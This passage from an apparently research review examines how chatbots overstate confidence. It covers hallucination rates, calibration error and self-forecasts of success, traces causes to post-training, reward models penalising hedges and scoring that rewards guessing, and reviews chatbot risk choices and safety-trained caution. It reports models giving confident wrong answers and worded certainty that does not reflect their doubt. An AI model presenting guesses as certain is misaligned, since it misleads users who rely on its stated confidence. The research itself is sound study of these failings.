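| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39 | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 26% | 22 | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than half the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2, but it gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, and most of its definite answers were wrong. Someone choosing between them by hallucination rate alone would have picked the model with the less trustworthy answers. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a model that abstained every time would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, and it is tiny by current standards if the "1.7B" in its name means 1.7 billion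 parameters.

A high hallucination rate does not prove overconfidence either. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, estimates that chance correctly, and answers every question, it gets 40 out of 100 wrong and has a hallucination rate of 100%, although it is perfectly calibrated. The instruction to answer "only if confident" does not specify how confident the model should be. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, so guessing is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, but a hospital or law firm might want a much higher threshold.

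A model can guess more often without changing its net score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two versions of Claude Fable on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed the same. Users might prefer the newer version if they can check its answers and the older one if they cannot.

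Two details affect the comparison. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers the current set of 3,000 questions once. The Claude Fable results may also include another model's answers, because the product can pass questions on. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 had passed 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to Claude Opus 4.8.

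### Confidence on very hard questions

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed to be difficult for the strongest models. Those models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. The final set has 2,500 questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam ranks models by accuracy but also lists a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. The calculation resembles the one for ConfidenceBench, except that it squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

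Calibration error depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence for every answer. If it gets 10% of the questions right, its calibration error is 80 points. If a later version gets 70% right and still reports 90% every time, the error falls to 20 points, even though the new version is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy on the exam has risen a great deal since early 2025, and that alone could have reduced calibration errors.

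Chatbots' confidence falls on harder questions, but by less than it should. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to rate how decisively other models worded each step of their reasoning, from 0 for heavy hedging to 1 for flat assertion. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 63% accuracy on mathematics competition problems to 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but its decisiveness only dropped from 0.83 to 0.68. The larger QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 87% to 11%, and its decisiveness from 0.75 to 0.55.

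The ratings cover all the reasoning steps, many of which may be correct even when the final answer is wrong, so these figures don't strictly measure a calibration gap. But a reader who judged the answers by their tone would have had little warning that about nine in ten were wrong.

### Does hedged wording mean doubt?

Most users never ask a chatbot for a percentage, and judge its confidence by phrases such as "this is clearly" or "it might be". Gani and colleagues studied whether such phrases match a reasoning model's internal confidence. No one can measure that confidence directly, so they estimated it in three ways. The first method measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few possible next tokens. The second combines token probabilities with the model's internal activity, and carries confidence over from one step to the next. The third has the model rewrite the same step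 ten times from the same starting point, and counts how many versions agree with the original.

Across whole chains of reasoning, decisive wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the model's confidence as estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with its confidence as estimated from repeated sampling. (A correlation of 1 means the two measures rank the chains in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.) So a firmly worded argument may well reach a different conclusion if the user asks the same question again.

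Training a model to reason at length can also change its tone without a matching change in confidence. Gani and colleagues compared the ordinary version of the small open model Qwen2.5 with a version that other researchers had trained on long written-out solutions. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58. The confidence estimate based on internal activity hardly changed, from 0.91 to 0.93, and the estimate based on token probabilities fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. The version trained on solutions wrote more self-questioning and corrections, but much of this seems to be a writing style it picked up from the examples. Prompts asking the reasoning models to match their wording to their confidence made almost no difference on average.

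The numerical gaps warrant some caution because they depend on the divisor the researchers chose. To fit token probabilities onto a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers divided their measure by 8 and capped the result. This choice affects the correlations less. Most of the models were also small open ones, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial chatbots.

### Forecasting success before trying

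Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to forecast their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still tended to give higher forecasts to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones overestimated their success less, but OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no such trend.

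The researchers then offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, which it could accept or decline one at a time. A successful job earned $1 and a failed one cost $1. The model could see its earlier jobs and their results while deciding. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, and ran 512 of these sequences.

A job is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above 50%, as in a quiz that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Accepting all of these jobs earns zero on average, while a model with perfect foresight would accept half of them and earn 50 cents per offer.

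OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed the share of jobs it accepted over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet began accepting far fewer jobs, about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end than at the start.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had some ability from the start to tell which jobs it could do, but it had wasted this ability by accepting too many jobs. The ability itself did not improve. Suppose a model succeeds at 60% of the jobs in the half it rates more highly. If it takes only those jobs, it earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 10 cents per offer. If it takes every job, failures in the other half wipe out this gain.

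Claude 3.5 Sonnet also accepted fewer jobs than its own forecasts implied it should. By the ninth job, all of the models still forecast success more than half the time on average, even though they could not do half of the jobs. Many of the larger models turned down far more jobs than before, although their stated confidence had dropped only slightly. Barkan and colleagues conclude that these models were risk averse and that their decisions were broadly rational given their forecasts. The problem was that the forecasts were too high. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, risk aversion partly made up for overconfidence, so correcting only the risk aversion would have led it to accept more jobs that it would fail.

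The models' forecasts of their own success did not generally become more accurate as they worked through a task. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems that needed many steps, and gave a new forecast after each step. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, because their confidence gradually rose even on tasks they would fail. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident.

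In the first two experiments, the researchers had to switch off extended reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the whole task before giving its forecast. They left it on for some models in the third experiment, where reasoning models forecast no better than the others and sometimes worse. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and the trend across Anthropic's models suggests that its later ones may do better.

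### How general is overconfidence?

The same model can look well calibrated on one test and overconfident on another. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had a calibration error of 7.6 points on ConfidenceBench, not far from the human volunteer's 5.3. But on the original AA-Omniscience, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer on 81% of the questions it did not get right. The difference may lie partly in the questions, but the tests also differ in how a model can express doubt. On ConfidenceBench it can give an answer with, say, 25% confidence, while on AA-Omniscience it has to decline to answer. GPT-5 may often have answered on AA-Omniscience even when it would have given its answer a low confidence.

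How overconfident a model appears depends as much on the questions as on the model. Nearly all the models on ConfidenceBench were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics, including some that did badly overall. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough. This method tends to keep the questions that models get wrong, so it exaggerates how often they are wrong in ordinary use. The programming forecasts are stronger evidence of a general tendency, because the researchers used every task in an existing set and all the models erred in the same direction.

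Overconfidence is therefore common in chatbots but not universal, and a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of a good result on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was off by an average of 11 points on the quiz questions, which is tolerable for many purposes, but on the long software tasks its forecasts started too high and got worse.

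## Why does a model's confidence exceed its accuracy?

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, is the best-documented cause. Experiments show that it makes the model's confidence less accurate, partly because it rewards confident wording. Researchers have also proposed that common tests reward guessing, that models overrate answers presented as their own, and that models copy the way people talk when they state their confidence as a figure.

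### Calibration before and after post-training

On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for the tokens A, B, C and D, without asking it for a percentage. By this measure, large base models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence roughly matches their accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that the largest Anthropic model tested, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the GPT-4 base model "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, but says that post-training significantly hurt its calibration.

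Base models are calibrated because of the way developers train them. Training minimises a loss, which is larger when the model gave less probability to the text that came next. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model puts 70% on one that is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Putting 60% on that answer would lower the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model towards 60%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. However, they have to assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

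The researchers tested the idea on open questions, which a model can answer in many different words. For each question they sampled 50 replies, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many of the assistant versions were poorly calibrated, and these were typically overconfident.

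Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one small model, Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained on example answers to instructions were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse calibrated. Unlike training on example answers, training on preferences uses a different kind of loss from base training. This is only one family of models, but the result suggests that training on preferences harms calibration more than training on example answers does.

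Maximising a reward can cause overconfidence even when the reward does not depend on tone. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of its replies and B in 40%, and these shares match each answer's chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. It would earn 0.60 by always answering A. Training therefore pushes the share of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

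This damage may be partly reversible. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of post-trained models on three tests. With two options, that setting turns a probability of 95% into about 76%. The models' unadjusted probabilities were too extreme, but they still carried useful information about which answers were likely to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* cautions that more intensive reinforcement learning might do harm that a temperature change can't undo.

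*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison with six newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It tested each assistant version with a plain text prompt and in the chat format, which marks every message as coming from the user or the assistant. The table shows the average calibration error on MMLU, in percentage points.

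| How the researchers measured confidence | Base model | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is right | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Choice of words from "very low" to "very high" | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

Post-training raised the error by every measure, and the chat format raised it slightly further. The errors in the last three rows look very large partly because the researchers asked about all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that stated 90% confidence in every option would therefore have an error of 65 points.

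Reasoning can also disturb calibration, sometimes towards underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the replies. Their explanation is that a model can't predict its final answer before it has reasoned, so base training can't easily adjust the probabilities. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on the school-level problems, but overconfident on a harder set.

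### Rewards for a confident tone

In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, the chatbot will learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

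Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias directly by adding either a high confidence score, from 7 to 10, or a low one, from 0 to 3, to the same answer. The reward models consistently rated the version with the high confidence score higher, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair. The stated confidence of two small chatbots was also spread over a wide range before training on preferences, but mostly near the top afterwards.

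Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Chatbots trained with the corrected reward model were better calibrated than those trained on the same prompts with the ordinary one, and they were about as accurate. On one set of school mathematics problems, the correction cut a Llama model's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with standard training. These results are strong evidence that biased rewards cause some of the overconfidence, at least in small open models.

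Reward models also penalise hedged wording. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. Plain statements contain no words of certainty, but people treat them as confident. When 25 participants saw only the opening words of a chatbot's answers, they chose to rely on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

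The reward model seems to have exaggerated a mild human bias against hedging. Under the usual training method, a score gap of d implies a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, so the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording would imply 99.7%. Yet in the human ratings that developers used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters were not biased towards certainty.

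Some of those hedged answers may have been worse, since people tend to hedge when they know less. The experiment by Leng and colleagues avoids this problem because it compared answers that differed only in their confidence score.

More recent reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested significantly favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. A chatbot trained on such scores would probably learn to leave its doubts out. In the tests for *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), chatbots hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones, so their wording still gave a weak warning of error.

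### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames the way researchers score models. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

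Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under standard scoring even a random guess scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but might still score an abstention below an answer containing errors.

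They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile when this figure is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives the condition p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points:

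| Chance of being right | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

The same arithmetic applies when developers use such scores as training rewards. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a model does better on average by answering than by abstaining when its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and 99% when λ = 100. The usual reward for problems with checkable answers has λ = 0, so the threshold is zero and a model never gains by abstaining.

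Kalai and colleagues trace models' lack of answers to pretraining rather than to scoring. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability over many dates. It is overconfident only if it puts too much probability on one date or states a date as if it were certain.

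The arithmetic is sound, but its role in making chatbots overconfident is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results. Their argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would state 90% confidence in a guess. A model could maximise its score by answering every question and stating only 1% confidence in each answer. The argument therefore accounts better for wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, where models often answered when they should have abstained, than for inflated percentages on ConfidenceBench.

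### Confidence in its own answers

The chat format marks which messages are the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that this affects the model's confidence, so they showed assistant models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared in the assistant's message in one version and in the user's message in the other. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared in the assistant's message.

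| Models and test | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

In their abstract, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that models gave "up to 26% higher confidence" to their own responses. This seems to refer to the average gap of 26.8 points for choices of words on MMLU. The gap varied widely between models and was 46.1 points for the larger Qwen model but 2.5 for the larger Llama model.

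The models were more confident in the assistant's answer than in the user's. This is surprising because chatbots often agree too readily with their users, a habit known as sycophancy, which would raise confidence in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer was likely to be right. Their results establish the difference in confidence but do not establish this explanation for it.

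On MMLU, labelling an answer as the assistant's raised the models' confidence in it, even though they had not produced it. The researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, including options the model would not have chosen. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

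The remedy, which requires no retraining, is to present the answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is. On MMLU, this reduced the six models' average calibration error by 9.8 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 17.9 points when it was measured by stated percentages and 26.1 points when it was measured by choices of words. Someone using an ordinary chatbot could copy the question and answer into a new conversation and ask how likely the answer is to be right.

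Presenting a model's answers as the user's reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. A model's confidence in a question's four options should add up to 100%, because exactly one is right. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with definite answers, so this remedy may not work as well for business advice or other matters of judgement.

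### Confidence figures as text

A model's stated confidence is itself generated text. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that a model trained on human writing learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. People may write "I'm 95% sure" far more often than "I'm 35% sure", and a model could pick up the habit. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. All three authors are also affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and they promote an alternative to language models in the paper.

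The confidence figures that models give do seem to be habitual. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies per question from three small open models, using a large set of mathematics questions. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered around a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

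The clustering is also hard to remove through training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from replies it produces, so it gets little feedback on confidence figures it rarely states. Suppose its chance of being right is 50%, but it states 95% in 99 of 100 replies and 50% in the other. Stating 50% would give it a better Brier score. But by Wang and colleagues' formula, the push towards 50% is about 25 times weaker than if the model used both figures equally often.

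When researchers trained a Qwen model with a reward for good calibration, its calibration error fell, but its stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The habit may not come from human writing, because all three models had been through post-training, which could have produced the same clustering. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base models, which have had no preference training. The models' token probabilities were off by only 6.2 points on average, but their stated percentages were off by 39.3, an error that preference training cannot explain. Base models follow instructions poorly, though, and the percentages from some of them may not be real estimates of confidence.

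### How the causes compare

The evidence is strongest for biased rewards and the ownership effect, because for both, researchers changed one factor and measured the result. The explanations based on test scores and imitation of human speech are plausible but remain inferences.

The size of each effect depends on how researchers measure confidence. When they use token probabilities, post-training accounts for most of the error, since base models start out well calibrated. When models state their confidence as a percentage on MMLU, the average error was already 39 points in base models and rose to 61 in assistants using the chat format. Presenting the answer as the user's reduces the error by about 18 points, which would bring it to roughly 43. On these figures, removing all the error added by post-training would still leave 39 of the 61 points.

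Nor does post-training make overconfidence inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 is a post-trained assistant too, and on ConfidenceBench it slightly underrated its own accuracy.

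## Do chatbots take the sure option when the gamble is worth more?

Most of the chatbots in the largest recent lottery experiment take the gamble when it is worth more on average than the sure option, and prefer the sure option only when the two are worth the same. A few models turn down better gambles, and some accept worse ones.

GPT-4 mostly chose the safer lottery, both when the two options were worth the same on average and when the gamble was worth more. This caution loses money only in the second case. A sure £5 is worth the same as a 50% chance of £10, but someone who takes a sure £4 over that gamble gives up £1 on average. A test with options of equal value can therefore show that a model leans towards safety, but not that it loses money by doing so.

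### Equal and better gambles

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) tested both cases on nine chatbots in June 2026. Each question offered a sure option and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses between £0.20 and £12. The researchers ran each model as 30 separate participants who made 90 choices each, and listed the gamble first in half of the questions.

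When the options had equal expected values, eight of the nine models gambled on only 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. The ninth, GPT-4o mini, gambled on 56.6%. When the expected values differed, the models varied much more:

| Share of trials on which the model gambled | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 94.3–99.9% | 0.2–10.0% |
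| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

The five models in the first row prefer the sure option almost only when it and the gamble have equal expected value. The test was fairly strict, because many of the sure amounts were within 20% of the gamble's expected value. A chooser with a risk premium of −24%, like GPT-4.1's, would value a 50% chance of £10 at £3.80, so it would take a sure £4 instead. A model that accepts at least 94% of the gambles worth more than the sure amount can't be making such choices often.

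Llama 4 Maverick turned down the gamble about two times in three when it was worth more than the sure option, and gambled only slightly less often when it was worth less. This seems more like a general tendency to pick the sure option than a response to the gamble paying too little for its risk. GPT-4o mini also hardly responded to the amounts, but it leaned towards gambling, and did so on 53.6% of trials even when the gamble was worth less.

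Marks and Vollberg repeated the test with GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, framing it as a decision about whether to buy a stock before a news event. In most versions, both models almost always chose the option with the higher expected value, and didn't buy when the expected values were equal.

### Losses

Loss aversion could explain caution in bets that can lose money. Economists measure it with λ, the number by which a chooser multiplies losses before weighing them against gains. If λ is 2 and nothing else distorts the choice, someone will accept a 50% chance of losing £5 only if the other outcome is a gain of more than £10. Estimates for people are close to 2. Estimates for the nine chatbots ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and a chooser at the top of that range would accept the bet for a gain of about £8. Several models showed almost no loss aversion but still preferred the sure option in a tie, so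 loss aversion can't be the main reason for that preference.

Marks and Vollberg asked nine models to rate how an outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. When they rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine described gains as more intense than losses. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 but losses of the same size at only about −25. This asymmetry was mostly absent from the models' choices, and it disappeared or slightly reversed when two of the models rated many outcomes side by side. A chatbot's rating of how a loss would feel is therefore a poor guide to whether it will take the bet.

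### Calculation and wording

Reasoning models follow expected value more closely than models that answer directly. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people many versions of the same three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the options and whether the amounts were gains or losses. They then correlated each set of choices with those of an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected value, so a correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

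The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.86 and 1. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other leading conversational models scored below 0.5, and their choices often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options. The conversational models also moved much further from expected value when they saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of the stated odds.

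People scored only 0.14, but Ge and colleagues had chosen gambles similar to ones known to lead people away from expected value. With only three pairs, the scores only roughly indicate how models handle gambles in general. A model can also score low by taking too many gambles, as well as by being too cautious.

When options have equal expected values, calculation can't settle the choice, and the wording of the question can matter a great deal. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models stories with three options. The safe option gained half a point for certain, the middle one had a 50% chance of one point, and the riskiest had a 25% chance of two points. Each story had two versions, one about an opportunity and one about a threat. The table combines the five models' choices in the three civilian stories.

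| Story | Safe | Middle | Riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game, scores level | 88.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Championship game, 15 points behind | 8.0% | 6.4% | 85.6% |
| Career move, opportunity | 41.6% | 52.0% | 4.8% |
| Career move, threat | 87.2% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Business merger, opportunity | 62.4% | 37.6% | 0% |
| Business merger, threat | 65.6% | 34.4% | 0% |

Payne interprets the championship result as the human tendency to take more risk when losing. But a coach wants to win, and expected points measure that poorly. With the scores level and two minutes left, even a half-point lead may be enough to win. A team that is 15 points behind gains nothing from losing by slightly less, so a risky attack makes sense. GPT-4o gave this reason, writing that the safe play was "unlikely to alter the outcome in our favor". The models may have been responding sensibly to the story, although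 the stated payoffs were too small to overcome the deficit.

The career story is harder to explain this way and moved the models in the opposite direction. In three English-language stories about international crises, the models chose to escalate only once in about 700 decisions. When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical symbols, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 said every time that the options were equally good. So the caution in the merger story came from its business setting. Reasoning models were no less affected by the stories than the others. This is consistent with what Ge and colleagues found, because calculating the expected values in these stories only shows that the options are equally good.

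### Predictions about people

Researchers and planners sometimes ask a chatbot to predict what other people would choose. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, using transport surveys from four cities in which respondents had also chosen between lotteries. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and told each model to answer as that person.

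They summarised the choices with a number, r, by assuming that the utility of an amount x is x^(1−r) / (1−r). A risk-neutral chooser has an r of 0, and a higher r means more risk aversion.

| | Respondents | Actual choices | GPT-4o's predictions | o1-mini's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
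| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

One of the Sydney lotteries shows how large these differences are. It paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of 10.25. The formula gives a certainty equivalent of about 7.3 with the real respondents' r, 5.6 with the r from o1-mini's predictions and 1.7 with the r from GPT-4o's predictions. The survey offered sure amounts of 8, 6 and 4 instead of the gamble. A chooser with the respondents' r would take the sure 8 but gamble against 6 and 4. With the r from GPT-4o's predictions, a chooser would take even the sure 4, which is less than half of the gamble's average payoff.

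Song and colleagues conclude that both models were more risk averse than people, but in Hong Kong, by far the largest sample, o1-mini predicted less risk aversion than people showed. The results also depended on the language of the prompt. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's r was 0.357 with an English prompt and 0.951 with a Chinese one, compared with 0.130 for the respondents.

These are errors in predicting people's choices, and a model that overestimates how cautious other people are might still gamble when choosing for itself. The prompt may also have encouraged caution, because it described the survey as being about risk attitudes and instructed the model to weigh expected income against "potential risks".

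### Does safety training cause caution?

Developers train chatbots to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this could also make them cautious about money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested this by giving five models extra training on 178 short examples of good and bad answers. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the good answer is a refusal. They compared each model's attitude to risk before and after the training.

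The largest change was in Mistral 7B, a small open model with little earlier safety training. The researchers gave it $10 and asked how much it would bet on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar bet earns 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67, or about 15 cents, on average. Mistral's average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05, which cut its expected gain from 88 cents to 16. (This assumes that a winner also gets the stake back. If not, the gamble loses about 17 cents per dollar and betting less is right.)

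In another task, caution clearly lowered the average payoff. Mistral chose between six options, from a sure 28 to a gamble that paid 2 or 70. Its average choice moved from about the fourth option, which paid 34 on average, to the second, which paid 30.

In an earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) offered another version of Mistral a 50% chance of doubling its stake and a 50% chance of losing it. Betting and not betting had the same expected value, so the fall in its average bet from $6.98 to $1.82 cost it nothing on average. They also asked it to divide money between a US share index fund and government bonds, using past returns from recessions. The amount in shares fell from 43.26% to 4.22%, which may have been good advice, since shares often do badly in recessions. With figures from outside recessions, the fall was smaller, from 53.68% to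 34.91%.

Across the five models, a 10% rise in scores on questions about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty went with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking, depending on the task. But the sample is small, and Mistral had one of the largest changes in both scores and risk-taking. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on all three sets of questions, and the extra training hardly changed its attitude to risk. The results therefore don't show how much of a leading chatbot's caution came from its developer's own safety training. Among the 50 models that Ouyang and colleagues tested without extra training, the safer ones tended to be more cautious, but safety rankings explained only about 9% of the variation in risk rankings on a questionnaire and 8% on an investment task.

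Some of the change in Mistral may have been damage from the training rather than a new attitude to risk. After training on all three principles, it bet nothing whether the prompt told it to love risk, avoid it or be neutral. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as caution that instructions can't easily override. But the version trained only on harmlessness followed the same instructions, betting $9.00 when told to love risk and $0.10 when told to avoid it. Training another copy on the same number of examples with no ethical content would help show whether the ethical content mattered.

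### Investment forecasts after safety training

Ouyang and colleagues also had Mistral read transcripts of large American companies' earnings calls from 2015 to 2019. The model predicted how each company's capital spending would change over the next year, on a scale from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The average prediction was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 after training for harmlessness and 0.001 after training on all three principles. The researchers warn that such a model could lead firms to invest far too little.

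The forecasts aren't enough to support that conclusion. A score of zero could mean "no change", but the researchers also gave a zero when the model answered that the text contained no relevant information. A model that gave this answer for almost every text would average close to zero, while one that expected companies to cut investment would have a negative average.

The effect on accuracy was also mixed. Predictions from the versions trained on a single principle had a stronger statistical link to companies' later spending than the original model's predictions did. For the version trained on all three principles, the link was not statistically significant. But together with ordinary financial data such as cash flow, the predictions explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever version made them.

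### Caution without calculation

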